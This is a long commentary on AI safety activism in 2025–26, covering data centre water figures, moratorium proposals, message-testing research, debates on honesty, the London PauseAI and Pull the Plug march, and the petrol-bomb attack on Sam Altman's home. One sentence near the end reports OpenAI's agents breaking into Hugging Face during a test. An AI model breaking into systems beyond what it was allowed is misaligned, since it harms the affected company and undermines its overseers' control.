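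His best-known correction concerned *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao. She had written that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, would use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. Google had permission to take up to 169 litres a second, or about 5.3 billion litres a year. If that were a thousand times what the residents used, each would have used about 60 litres a year, less than a glass a day. Somebody had apparently confused litres with cubic metres, making the comparison wrong by a factor of a thousand. Hao acknowledged the error and corrected it.

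Even by the corrected figure, the centre running at its permitted maximum would have used about as much water as the whole district, in a region suffering a long drought. Masley expected it to use much less than the maximum, but residents were reasonable to object to the permit. Google later said it would start the project again with air cooling.

### Where the complaint holds

National averages don't show whether a town's reservoir is large enough. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, and the city went to court to keep a newspaper from getting the figures. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that a Meta data centre in Newton County, Georgia, was using about a tenth of the county's water, and that the county expected a shortage by 2030.

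The same report described a couple near the Meta site whose taps started running dry after construction began. Meta denied responsibility. Masley pointed out that if the project had damaged their well, construction was a more likely cause than the water used for cooling. He was right to separate the two, but the distinction matters more to an argument about chatbots than to the couple. If construction was the cause, any large building site could have given them the same trouble and just as good a reason to complain.

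A council can often fix a local water problem without stopping a data centre, since the company can use treated waste water or cool its computers with air. Air cooling usually takes more electricity, so saving water this way may add to demand on the grid. If campaigners object to both water and power use, the company may be able to reduce one only by increasing the other.

Water use is a sound objection to a particular data centre in a dry place, but not to AI in general, because the same objection would count more heavily against golf courses and many crops.

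### Degrowth and the moratorium proposals

Correcting the figure for water use per prompt doesn't answer degrowth critics, because they expect efficiency to encourage use. If water use per prompt halves while the number of prompts triples, total consumption rises by half. Someone who thinks rich countries already consume too much has no reason to welcome a more efficient data centre unless it replaces something worse.

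Friends of the Earth, whose American founders called for a conditional moratorium on nuclear reactors in 1971, makes a related argument in a British policy paper on AI and environmental justice. It criticises the belief that technology alone will solve social and environmental problems, saying this belief hides AI's harms and the need for wider change. It also objects to treating AI as either salvation or collapse, which suggests that not every environmental group wants AI gone.

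Proposals for moratoria spread quickly in 2025. In August the city of St Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year. In December more than 230 environmental groups, including Food & Water Watch and Greenpeace, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, citing electricity bills, water and the climate. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one the same month, also citing AI's effect on jobs and democratic control. In February 2026 legislators in New York proposed halting permits for at least three years while the state studied the effects.

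Even without a moratorium, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. A delayed project may still go ahead, though, and a company that loses one site can look for another.

A local ban therefore mostly moves frontier AI development elsewhere. A developer who can't build in St Charles can build in the next county, and training a model doesn't require a site near its users. Bans in several big states would slow it more, because land with enough electricity is scarce and a company might lose a year or two finding another site.

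A national moratorium would probably slow frontier training only after a while. Existing centres would keep running, and a company could move chips from serving customers to training or put newer chips in old buildings. Once those options ran out, it would have to build abroad. OpenAI and its partners announced a very large campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025. The American government could block that route by refusing export licences for the chips, but a law about water and electricity bills would give it little reason to.

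An environmental moratorium could end once a company paid for its own power stations and cooled its computers without fresh water, since that would meet most of the objections. The company could then train whatever it liked, and a safety researcher would have spent political effort on a delay that ended without anyone learning how to control a superintelligence. The ban would also have covered data centres for hospital records and online shopping. Degrowth critics see that breadth as an advantage, but it is what a pro-technology researcher fears.

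### What moves people to act

Campaigners also have survey evidence that environmental arguments work. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* In an earlier funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the Lab wrote that polls showed most people worried about AI and wanted stronger regulation, but hardly any of them joined a group or went to a protest. It proposed to tell different people about different harms, including job losses, warfare, surveillance and extinction, and to measure what they did as well as what they intended to do.

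The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British participants to read about different harms, then measured their willingness to act. The Lab had registered its plan for the experiment in advance. Environmental harms scored highest on the resulting index, at 100. Job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest of all. The scores show how the harms compare. They can't be percentages of people who acted, since only a little over a quarter of participants signed the real petition for AI regulation that the researchers offered them.

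Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when the harm was happening now and when it affected others, especially those they felt responsible for.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about extinction, which mobilised people least in their test of about a thousand respondents. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential change and can't find a place for themselves in a story where everyone dies. But jobs and children mobilised people most in their test, whereas jobs came well behind the environment in the British experiment. The low ranking of extinction is therefore probably more reliable than the exact order of the harms above it.

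The experiment is less useful for deciding whether to oppose data centres. Its petition asked for regulation of AI, not for a pause, and signing it took almost no effort. The experiment also can't show whether a person angry about water will keep supporting the campaign when it moves on to superintelligence. As further evidence for the result, the LessWrong essay compares the roughly 300 people at PauseAI's London protest in February 2026 with a Pennsylvania petition that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But signing a petition about your own town is much easier than travelling to a march, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

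The climate movement offers better support for starting with nearby harms, but the comparison doesn't fit data centres well. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits climate campaigners with uniting many kinds of groups, partly by connecting traffic pollution with the long-term danger. Exhaust fumes caused both of those harms. A data centre's water use has no such connection with a superintelligence escaping control, so a rule that fixed one problem would usually leave the other unsolved.

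### Ng's attack on message testing

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026), a letter in his newsletter, the computer scientist Andrew Ng objected to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and the education company Coursera, wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared that AI would cause human extinction, although he deeply disagreed with them.

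Ng didn't name the study. He described it as a large one by "a UK group" and credited the blog AI Panic for pointing it out. It was probably the Social Change Lab's, since Reletter's *AI Panic*, a directory page for the blog, lists the title of an article about that study. Ng told readers to expect a flood of arguments about warfare and the environment because the argument about extinction had failed.

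He called AI-enabled warfare alarming and wanted serious efforts to limit AI's effect on the environment, but he complained that campaigners take a one-sided view of such questions to suit themselves. He thought the public already believed data centres were far worse for the environment than they are, and that obstructing them would harm the environment because they are so efficient for the work they do. He suggested judging opponents of AI by whether their position stays consistent or changes with whatever seems likely to persuade people.

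The Lab's funding appeal partly supports him. One objective was to find at least three to five areas of concern, and ways of presenting them, that would make people more willing to act. The Lab also promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately". The objective did not require the messages to reflect the campaigners' own reasons for worrying.

Testing messages is not lying, though Ng's letter treats the research itself as the offence. A charity that learns donors respond more to one child's story than to statistics can still tell a true story. The Lab tested which harms moved people, and Ng himself listed most of those harms as serious. Whether the research leads to deception depends on how people use it. A campaigner who reads the results would mislead people about water by repeating the bottle-of-water claim, but not by describing The Dalles accurately.

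Campaigners can talk about nearer harms without dropping the risk of extinction. According to the University of Zurich's account of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines, people could tell theoretical dangers from specific problems and took both seriously.

Ng criticised one-sided campaigning in his letter, but his historical example is also one-sided. He wrote that oil companies spent years creating fear of nuclear energy, and that this fear held back nuclear power and led to millions of premature deaths. Fear did contribute to closures such as Germany's, but weak demand probably did more to end American reactor orders, and much of the fear came from weapons tests and accidents.

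His consistency test is the most useful part. Someone who campaigned about extinction in 2023, copyright in 2024 and water in 2026 owes her listeners an explanation. She may have a good one, since she can hold all three concerns and still rank them. But if she wouldn't care about a hospital using as much water, her listeners are entitled to know that.

### The case for strict honesty

Connor Leahy and a co-author called Gabe had made a much more demanding argument about honesty in their October 2023 essay "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", which was aimed at other safety researchers. They had met many who privately thought AGI development should stop but publicly supported only what seemed politically feasible. Their main example was the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which a company keeps building stronger models and promises to add safeguards as they become more dangerous.

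They defined lying broadly, as hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably lead people to believe false things. They thought this was both wrong in itself and bad strategy. People had often told them that they were a minority and that most of the safety community didn't want to stop, a natural conclusion when so few of its members said they did. Each researcher who kept quiet to seem reasonable therefore made the next one who spoke up look more extreme. Leaders and funders also set an example, so a little evasion from them could teach a whole community to be evasive.

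Commenters on the essay objected that this was not what most people mean by "lie". One compared the researchers to someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it might pass, and who is honest as long as she doesn't deny wanting $20. Another, who worked on animal advocacy, thought no social movement would have achieved anything without compromise. A third wondered whether the silent researchers didn't think AGI development should stop, in which case Leahy and Gabe were mistaking disagreement for dishonesty.

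One of the authors answered some of this criticism in *On Lies and Liars*. A critic had argued that leaving something out can't be lying, because witnesses in court swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth. The author thought this was one of the worst replies he had received.

Another commenter gave an example similar to the data centre problem. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then mentioned jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, said that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". His answer about jobs could have been entirely true and still left the senators with the wrong idea of what worried him.

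### The case for leaving allies' claims alone

The LessWrong essay on extinction messages takes the opposite view: "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." It suggests a division of labour, in which the public makes an issue impossible for politicians to ignore and experts turn the pressure into workable rules. On this view, a resident who misstates a data centre's water use at a public meeting still helps by adding to the pressure. Katja Grace similarly remarks that obstruction doesn't need discernment.

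Correcting allies also has drawbacks. A safety researcher who lectures residents at a town meeting about millilitres of water per prompt will sound as if she is defending the company. She may also be wrong, because the local reservoir can be running low even when the national figures are right. And if the residents are wrong, the company's engineers and publicists will correct them without her help.

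But the division of labour fails when a wrong number changes what people ask for. If residents believe that each prompt uses a bottle of water, they may demand limits on chatbots when they need a better water contract. The essay calls for "informed pressure" and concedes that the overlap between popular harms and frontier safeguards is its least proven claim. A false claim can also make people doubt other claims made alongside it. Engineers and other techno-optimists are the most likely to check the arithmetic on water, and they are the people a safety researcher most needs to convince that AI might kill everyone.

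### Five ways to handle a false claim

The claim that every email uses a bottle of water is easy to judge. A campaigner who makes it knowing the figures is lying, and one who hasn't spent the ten minutes needed to check it is careless. Good consequences don't justify making the claim. *Let the lie come into the world, even dominate the world*, an essay defending strict honesty, gives the example of a person who robs a bank, gives the money to a friend and says he won it at poker. The friend is richer but has lost the chance to refuse stolen money. Likewise, a voter who supports a moratorium because of a false number has lost the chance to decide whether the true number would have been enough.

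Sharing an ally's post that contains a wrong figure is almost as bad as stating the figure oneself, because readers see the safety researcher's name above the claim and can't see her private doubts. She can still share the news in the post, such as the date of a hearing, and say that the figure is wrong.

Silence is harder to judge, because nobody can correct every mistake their allies make. The title of the essay on honesty continues "but not through me", which is a sensible limit. A campaigner is responsible for the beliefs that her own silence produces. If a stranger repeats the claim online, her silence doesn't suggest that she agrees. If she shares a platform with the speaker or signs the same press release, the audience will reasonably assume that she does. She should get the wrong figure removed from a joint leaflet before it is printed, and give the true one whenever a journalist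 or a resident asks. With an ally she knows, a private message usually works better than a public correction, and it gives the ally a chance to fix the mistake.

People can march beside someone who believes the claim without endorsing it, since they are there to support a demand and few of them agree with every placard. An organiser has more responsibility than a marcher because she chooses the speakers and writes the slogans. She should also make sure the demand is clear, because people can form a conflationary alliance around "data centre" as easily as around "AI", with half the crowd wanting cheaper electricity and the other half wanting an end to frontier training.

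People who care about honesty disagree most about using a true argument that isn't one's own reason. Leahy and Gabe's definition would rule this out whenever it hides what the speaker believes. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* explains that literal truth isn't enough to prevent deception, because everyone chooses which true things to mention and can choose them so as to mislead. Since everyone has to select, an absolute rule against leaving out one's beliefs is also impossible to follow. A speaker with three minutes at a planning hearing, for example, has to omit most of hers.

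A safety researcher's omission matters when it would change how listeners treat her argument. Suppose she correctly tells a county board that a proposed data centre would take a tenth of the county's water, but she would oppose the centre even if it used recycled water, because of the AI models it might train. If the board asks whether recycled water would satisfy her and she answers by discussing pipes and treatment plants, she misleads the board and wastes its time. She could avoid this by saying at the start that the county may not have enough water and that she came mainly because she fears what the centre will be used for. Some residents will find that fear strange, but they can still check the claim about water.

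## The London joint protest and the debate it started, 2026

On 4 February 2026, Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, announced a march with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns mainly on the harms AI is already doing. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*, that he thought it would be the first coalition protest by different groups of AI activists. He added that, in his experience, nearly everyone in AI safety liked such protests in theory but had misgivings once they faced working with people who don't emphasise extinction.

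### One march with two demands

Pull the Plug was founded at the end of 2025. According to Transformer, its founders were Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Despite its name, the group says on its website, "We're not pulling the plug on AI", and that its target is a handful of AI billionaires who make decisions for everyone else.

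The group asks the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and to carry out whatever the assemblies decide. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts and then recommend policies.

PauseAI UK wanted the head of every AI company to support a "pause in principle", which PauseAI defined as agreeing to pause if every competitor paused at the same time and independent auditors checked. It counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as having already agreed, although one marcher thought his exact words were "I think so". The request is modest because it doesn't oblige anyone to stop first. Pull the Plug's demand for an assembly is more open-ended, since the assembly might vote to pause AI, ban image generators, or approve most of what the companies are doing.

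The march took place on Saturday 28 February. It went from OpenAI's office near King's Cross past Meta, DeepMind and Google, with speeches at each stop, and ended with a discussion in a church. The sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, advertised free food at the discussion. An Extinction Rebellion text reposted in *for concern of biocultural regionalists* (Salleh, 2026) lists the other organisers as Mad Youth Organise, Blaksox and Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies.

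Nobody made a proper count. PauseAI announced more than 300 marchers, and Pull the Plug put the day's total at 500, including people at the discussion. The text that Salleh reposted gives nearly 300. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer writes of marching with "thousands", which is almost certainly wrong because every other figure is in the hundreds. Miller considers even 300 highly uncertain, since there was nowhere to see the whole crowd at once.

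It is also unclear how many of the marchers each group brought. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) says the two groups turned out in equal numbers. Another marcher guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug had three times as many people, but Miller says PauseAI had more sign-ups. A reader of his post put PauseAI's sign-ups at 227 and recalled that about 75 people came to its June 2025 protest after more than 100 signed up. At that rate, 227 sign-ups would produce up to 170 marchers, which fits Miller's account much better than the other marcher's guess.

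### How Miller kept the groups apart

Miller set up the march so that the two groups would be easy to tell apart. PauseAI UK had its own branding, sign-up page and demand, all about future AI. On the page, it supported the demand with scientists' warnings of extinction. The other group's sign-up form described how AI was changing the way people in Britain work, write and talk to each other.

PauseAI also seems to have had second thoughts about the march's name. When 24 people had registered, the heading on PauseAI's page was "March Against the Machines". By the time 92 had registered, the heading was "AI Safety March", though the old name remained at the top of the description. PauseAI gave no reason for the change, but it describes its members as techno-optimists, so it had an obvious reason to avoid a name that sounds opposed to technology.

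In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller gives two reasons for focusing on human-level and superhuman AI. It directs effort towards the worst risks, and he expects it to help the group grow faster, because anyone who becomes frightened of advanced AI will look for an organisation that focuses on it. He describes job losses, killer robots and extinction as points on one spectrum that people move along as AI gets more powerful, and thinks the nearer harms are a good stepping stone. He also values having the demand in the group's name, since campaigners are often tempted to weaken their demands.

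This arrangement lets each group tell journalists clearly what it wants. It is much less helpful to the people in the crowd, who hear every speech and whose attendance counts as support for all of them.

### What a techno-optimist heard

One marcher, who had never been to a protest before, published *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) on LessWrong. The marcher believed that everyone would die if AI companies built superintelligence, but otherwise expected AI to be good for humanity.

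One marcher enjoyed walking with people who didn't want humanity to destroy itself, but found most of the speeches disappointing. One speaker attacked monopolies. Another complained that nuclear reactors would power new data centres, in the marcher's words "as if we're supposed to think nuclear power is a bad thing". The marcher favours designer babies, and somebody was handing out leaflets against them. The marcher joined in with "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" but not with "Stop the slop!", and was furious at a chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement.

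The discussion in the church was friendlier. At the marcher's table, three people worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. People at another table all agreed on a right to hide the AI button in WhatsApp. When the organisers summed up for the whole room, extinction was only the first item on a long list.

The marcher concluded that the day had felt like "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". The marcher thought PauseAI had not behaved badly and might attend another of its protests, but probably not one organised jointly with a group the marcher disliked. The march also put off someone on the other side, for the opposite reason. The blogger sayyesdono, who complained of AI hype, was there too and disliked the "doomer" speeches.

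Two complaints are too few to show what 300 people thought. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer, who relies on technology in creative work, found the placards thoughtful and not at all anti-technology. Transformer reported meeting a musician who would allow AI only for legitimate uses, under a kind of licence, and three picture-book authors and illustrators with a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything". It also reported meeting a man with a master's degree in computational intelligence who said he wasn't a Luddite but wouldn't like to promote human extinction.

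People's attitudes to technology didn't always match those of their group. A speaker outside Google praised Merlin, an app that identifies birds by their song. One commenter on the LessWrong post, a keen birdwatcher, was happy with the march overall but found the app deeply offensive, saying that people are supposed to learn birdsong from old cassettes and old men in hides.

Other replies defended the march. A full-time PauseAI volunteer pointed out that its audience was journalists and the general public, not readers of LessWrong, and thought the joint march had barely weakened the message. Some PauseAI supporters also tried to change the tone from inside. One started a chant about superintelligence at the front of the march, which some marchers took up. PauseAI UK's members then argued for days over the word "techbro", and those who opposed using it seem to have won.

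### The argument about Miller's post

Miller had also posted his announcement on LessWrong and asked for opinions. One reader doubted his claim that most people in AI safety liked big tents in theory. This reader, like many others, feared that conflationary alliances would backfire, and saw the Trump administration as an example. Miller admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, but said most of the people he had talked to wanted to use the public's many other worries about AI to build support for shared policies.

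The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term "conflationary alliance" in a 2023 LessWrong essay about the word "consciousness". When he asked people what they meant by the word, they described quite different experiences. Nearly all of them thought consciousness was precious, so they seemed to agree as long as nobody asked for a definition. Members of such an alliance have a reason to avoid defining the term precisely, because doing so would show some of them that the others were defending something else.

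By that standard, the London march was only partly conflationary. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI Global, told the marchers outside DeepMind that they did not agree on everything and had different concerns, but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". He was frank about their differences, but the claim of a shared conclusion was a stretch, because a citizens' assembly might not want to slow anything down, and a licence for legitimate uses would restrict products but not training.

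The most substantial criticism on LessWrong was that safety researchers need people to understand their situation before they need more allies. The critic listed what people have to grasp:

- AI systems keep getting more capable.
- The companies really are trying to build something that surpasses every human, and to have AI do the research that improves it.
- Nobody has a reliable science of controlling what such a system would want.
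- Competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone.

Even employees of AI companies tend to lose sight of these points, so the critic found that talk of present harms usually distracted from them. The critic thought a big coalition would make sense if researchers already had a helpful policy that politicians might accept. But no government, in the critic's view, would ban private individuals from owning more than eight AI chips, for example, unless it understood the danger fairly accurately.

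PauseAI's defenders reply that few people can explain the greenhouse effect in detail, yet many support cutting emissions, and that "creating something smarter than yourself is dangerous" is no harder to understand than "carbon dioxide warms the planet". They are probably right that people can support a general demand without understanding the details. But a limit on chips would make people who own powerful computers lose something they value. They would want to know why, and a vague unease about AI might not be enough.

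Another reader objected to Pull the Plug's demand for binding citizens' assemblies on AI, saying they would probably be a disaster given what much of the public believes about vaccines, GM crops and nuclear power. Someone replied that in an assembly, unlike an opinion poll, a small number of people are paid to spend time on one question and hear experts at length. As they understood it, this works fairly well.

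That answers the charge of ignorance well, but it doesn't remove the worry. The opponents of GM crops and nuclear power included well-informed people who disagreed with the industry about values, and an AI assembly would include some too. Much would also depend on who chose the experts and worded the question. "Should companies pause training until they can show it is safe?" leaves much less room for an overly broad answer than "How should AI be developed?". The discussion in the church wasn't a fair test of the idea, because the participants had chosen themselves by turning up to a protest.

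Readers on LessWrong also asked who ran Pull the Plug, whose website named nobody. Transformer's report on the march identified who ran the group but not who funded it. By autumn, the organisers said they had an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*.

### The case for "normies"

In April 2026 Transformer published *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are ordinary people outside AI circles). The essay goes further than Miller by suggesting that safety advocates may have to "cede enough control of their narrative" to make use of existing anger. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, so advocates may not get legislation to address extinction unless they join people with other concerns.

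Alex McCoy handled relations with the left at Humans First, a left-right group that relaunched as a conservative one that spring. He told Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's money and influence unless it allied with constituencies with power of their own. He thought the protests that mattered would be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He called these issues symptoms, and said the disease, which extinction campaigners were also fighting, was unaccountable billionaires trying to concentrate power.

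Many safety researchers are worried about a different problem. They think a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill everyone, whether a billionaire, a charity or an elected government built it. Breaking up the companies or taxing their owners would solve the problem McCoy describes but not this one. The two groups can campaign together as long as the immediate demand is to stop training, but their alliance could fall apart if a government offered to take over the companies and continue the work.

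John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns about extinction, also favours a broad movement and says advocates have to take "side roads". Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words. Reaching more people evidently requires some control over what the campaign's speakers say, which conflicts with the essay's recommendation to give up control.

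Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, rejects the idea of a popular movement. He told Transformer that a campaign which takes up everybody's cause, an "omnicause", would end up no longer campaigning on extinction. He also argues that the measures that draw crowds, such as data centre moratoriums, aren't necessarily good policy. He thinks the safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's mild support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. He admits he has no solution to the gap between insiders and everyone else.

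Readers raised other objections in comments at Transformer. One thought the essay's strategy would turn the issue into a left-wing cause, and that a purely left-wing movement wouldn't persuade a right-wing government. Another said the essay confused AI safety with AI governance, a much wider subject. This reader argued that unemployment is a serious problem for governments but not a safety problem, and that the organisers' rule of putting the people most affected at the centre makes little sense when the threat is to everybody. The reader also denied that job losses lead to loss of control, arguing that loss of control happens when an AI acts against its overseers.

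The essay got support from readers who had tried to join. One wrote that outsiders in safety organisations are "made to feel crazy or ostracized" if they don't share the belief in doom. Anonymous comments can't show how common this is. But if it is common, shared demands wouldn't be enough to hold a coalition together, because people who feel unwelcome tend to leave.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

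Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair. He had written online about extinction from AI. He had posted 34 messages over two years on PauseAI's public chat server as "Butlerian Jihadist", a name taken from the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

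PauseAI condemned the attack and said that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Holly Elmore told Goldman that the server belonged to the global organisation and that he had never had a role in PauseAI US, which vets its volunteers. Stop AI said he had joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after getting a firm yes. Both groups said he had never been a member.

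The attack also brought attention back to Stop AI's split from PauseAI over breaking the law in protests. "I kicked them out," Elmore said of Stop AI's two founders. They took up a style of civil disobedience that UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares to Extinction Rebellion's. The split looked prudent after threats led OpenAI to lock down its offices in November 2025. By April, Stop AI said it had removed both founders and that its present leaders were committed to nonviolence. One current leader, Valerie Sizemore, thought peaceful protest was now more important because it gives people an alternative to violence.

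Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blamed warnings of extinction. She told Goldman that when prominent people insist it is imminent, nobody should be surprised if an anxious young follower does something extreme. Transformer's essay replies in effect that climate campaigners have talked about existential stakes for decades without producing the violence this theory predicts. The comparison is imperfect because climate campaigners rarely say that everyone may be dead within five years. But people don't need to believe in extinction to become violent about AI. In the same month, according to Formosa Deportiva, someone fired into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for a data centre.

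Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence and wrote *Stop the Machines*, a book on anti-technology extremism, warned against lumping together people who want to eradicate technology by force and people who ask for regulation or a pause. He told Goldman that the extremists see technology as a single system whose parts all depend on each other, and that AI combines everything they fear about it. PauseAI believes nearly the opposite, that governments can remove one dangerous part and keep the rest.

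Lubrano also advised against dismissing critics of AI as technophobes. In his view, the original Luddites objected to how employers introduced machines, and turned to violence after nobody listened. He thought it was wrong to blame an attack on the mere existence of campaign groups.

### Pull the Plug turns to direct action

Miller's distinction between the two groups became more useful later in the year. By early October, Pull the Plug had about 300 members, some of them from Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and had adopted direct action. Its activists interrupted a technology industry dinner in London with a banner and shouts against the chip maker Nvidia. Fournes told Formosa Deportiva that such action was "extremely counterproductive" because it would let AI companies call the protesters criminals and turn the public against the whole movement.

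PauseAI could expel its own members for such tactics, as Elmore had done, but it had no say over a partner's members. Because each group had kept its own name and demand, PauseAI could criticise Pull the Plug without having to explain a joint organisation, though anyone who remembered the February march would know that the two groups had taken part together.

PauseAI UK also found that it could draw a crowd with the message about extinction. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and in September a researcher left Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. Weekly volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 after the break-in and reached 681 in the week of his warning. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds of people joined a later march organised by PauseAI UK. The article mentions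 no partner group, and all three marchers it quotes feared extinction. Miller called the march he announced for 21 November the "March Against AI Extinction", which clearly distinguished it from a general protest against technology companies.

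## PauseAI's safeguards, its break with PauseAI US and the company insiders' letter, 2026

Around June 2026, a few months after the London march, PauseAI leaders Matilda da Rui and Fournes published *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a plan for recruiting people with many different complaints about AI while still campaigning about extinction. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, had told PauseAI in Brussels that she agreed with it but needed more public support. Da Rui and Fournes started from this conversation and concluded that politicians already had good arguments for acting but lacked voters who would reward them for it.

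PauseAI wanted to supply those voters, so it had to grow quickly. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledged the objection that a mass movement would "drift, polarise, or turn anti-AI" and do harm. They listed five ways the movement could fail, two of which directly concern anti-technology allies.

### Luddite-coding and capture

"Luddite-coding" means people come to see PauseAI as opposed to technology or progress. Da Rui and Fournes would watch for news coverage that calls its members Luddites, and for supporters who describe themselves as anti-technology. They planned to have every chapter stick to a positive message about a solution, and to practise "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment". They thought PauseAI could recover from a reputation for Luddism, but only slowly.

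"Capture/drift" means that new members or outside groups pull the movement away from its purpose. The warning signs are chapters whose messages depart from PauseAI's core values, and entryism, in which members of another group join in order to take over. PauseAI had several remedies:

- A charter binds every national chapter to the same mission, public positions and values. A chapter can add to these but can't contradict them.
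- A brand licence lets a chapter use PauseAI's name, and the global organisation can revoke it.
- Every member signs a code of conduct.
- Local groups pass press requests to their national chapter, which passes the important ones to the global communications director.

If the German chapter began to campaign against nuclear power, for example, PauseAI Global could take away its name. The global team also wanted to own the chapters' websites and social media accounts so that it could take those away too, but it hadn't finished setting this up.

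A licence can control what a chapter publishes but not why people join. In a comment on the plan, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of its recruits were much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. He said the chapter kept its message to politicians and journalists on extinction, and that when someone brought up data centres, its volunteers tried to stick to the facts and return to the main subject. His estimate covers one small chapter, but it suggests that PauseAI's members may be much less focused on extinction than its leaflets are.

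Members with other priorities could have more influence if they chose the leaders. The Sierra Club turned against nuclear power through votes of its board, and its members backed the new policy. PauseAI has made a similar change harder by replacing a leadership group of about twenty people with a small paid team that reports to a board. Senior volunteers now advise through a council. This protects the message as long as the people in charge keep to it, but it gives less power to the volunteers who do most of the work.

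### How a broad church could keep one message

Da Rui and Fournes also wrote that reaching critical mass within two to three years "requires a broad church". They wanted language and alliances that would work across the mainstream political spectrum, and hoped to unite people around the idea that a handful of companies, caught in a race, threaten humanity's freedom to decide its own future.

An organisation can let anyone join and still keep its message consistent if it talks about only one thing. PauseAI's second international campaign tested this by using fear of unemployment to start conversations about catastrophe, under the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job". The French chapter recruited six partner organisations, collected more than seventy testimonies and held demonstrations in three cities at once.

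But someone who joins because she may lose her job will expect the group to care about her job. PauseAI's website lists "feeling at home with a group" as one of its values, and she may not feel at home if its spokespeople always change the subject. PauseAI also has little evidence that such people come to share its main concern. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that marchers who came to London because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" in the closing discussion. A reader who had been there denied this, saying that each table listed its worries, nobody seemed to change their mind, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march. The reader also complained that PauseAI's own speaker had not mentioned extinction.

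PauseAI distances itself from "general anti-AI sentiment" but doesn't rule out signing statements with people who feel it. Its logo appears on the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for many things besides a ban on superintelligence. The Institute is also PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman.

Another reader passed on a more general worry from a group chat, that better-organised interests use the political will a movement builds for their own ends. Its members cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways until, in their view, the industry took it over. A campaign against AI companies could likewise end with rules that protect the biggest ones from competition, or with China alone in the lead.

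Da Rui replied that this described a "blob", a crowd that shares a grievance but has no clear demand, such as Occupy Wall Street. Fournes added that a movement is harder to capture if its organisers build it around a precise request. That is probably the best argument for combining a varied membership with a narrow demand. Members can check whether a law stops the training of frontier models much more easily than whether it is "pro-human". But a precise demand doesn't protect the agency that later enforces the law from capture.

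### The break with PauseAI US

The charter and the licence did not apply to PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Da Rui and Fournes opened their plan by saying it concerned only PauseAI. A reader warned them that the public would never distinguish between the two organisations, and that each one's actions would reflect on the other unless one changed its name.

The comments soon turned to Holly Elmore's social media posts. Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety, wrote that she had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and had compared him to a supporter of slavery. He still told some people that PauseAI US was worth funding if it matched their values. Alvaro Cuba, who raises money for PauseAI US, defended her posts as a serious way to confront people with the group's belief that making AI more capable is morally wrong. He thought people who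 join AI companies otherwise hear little except praise.

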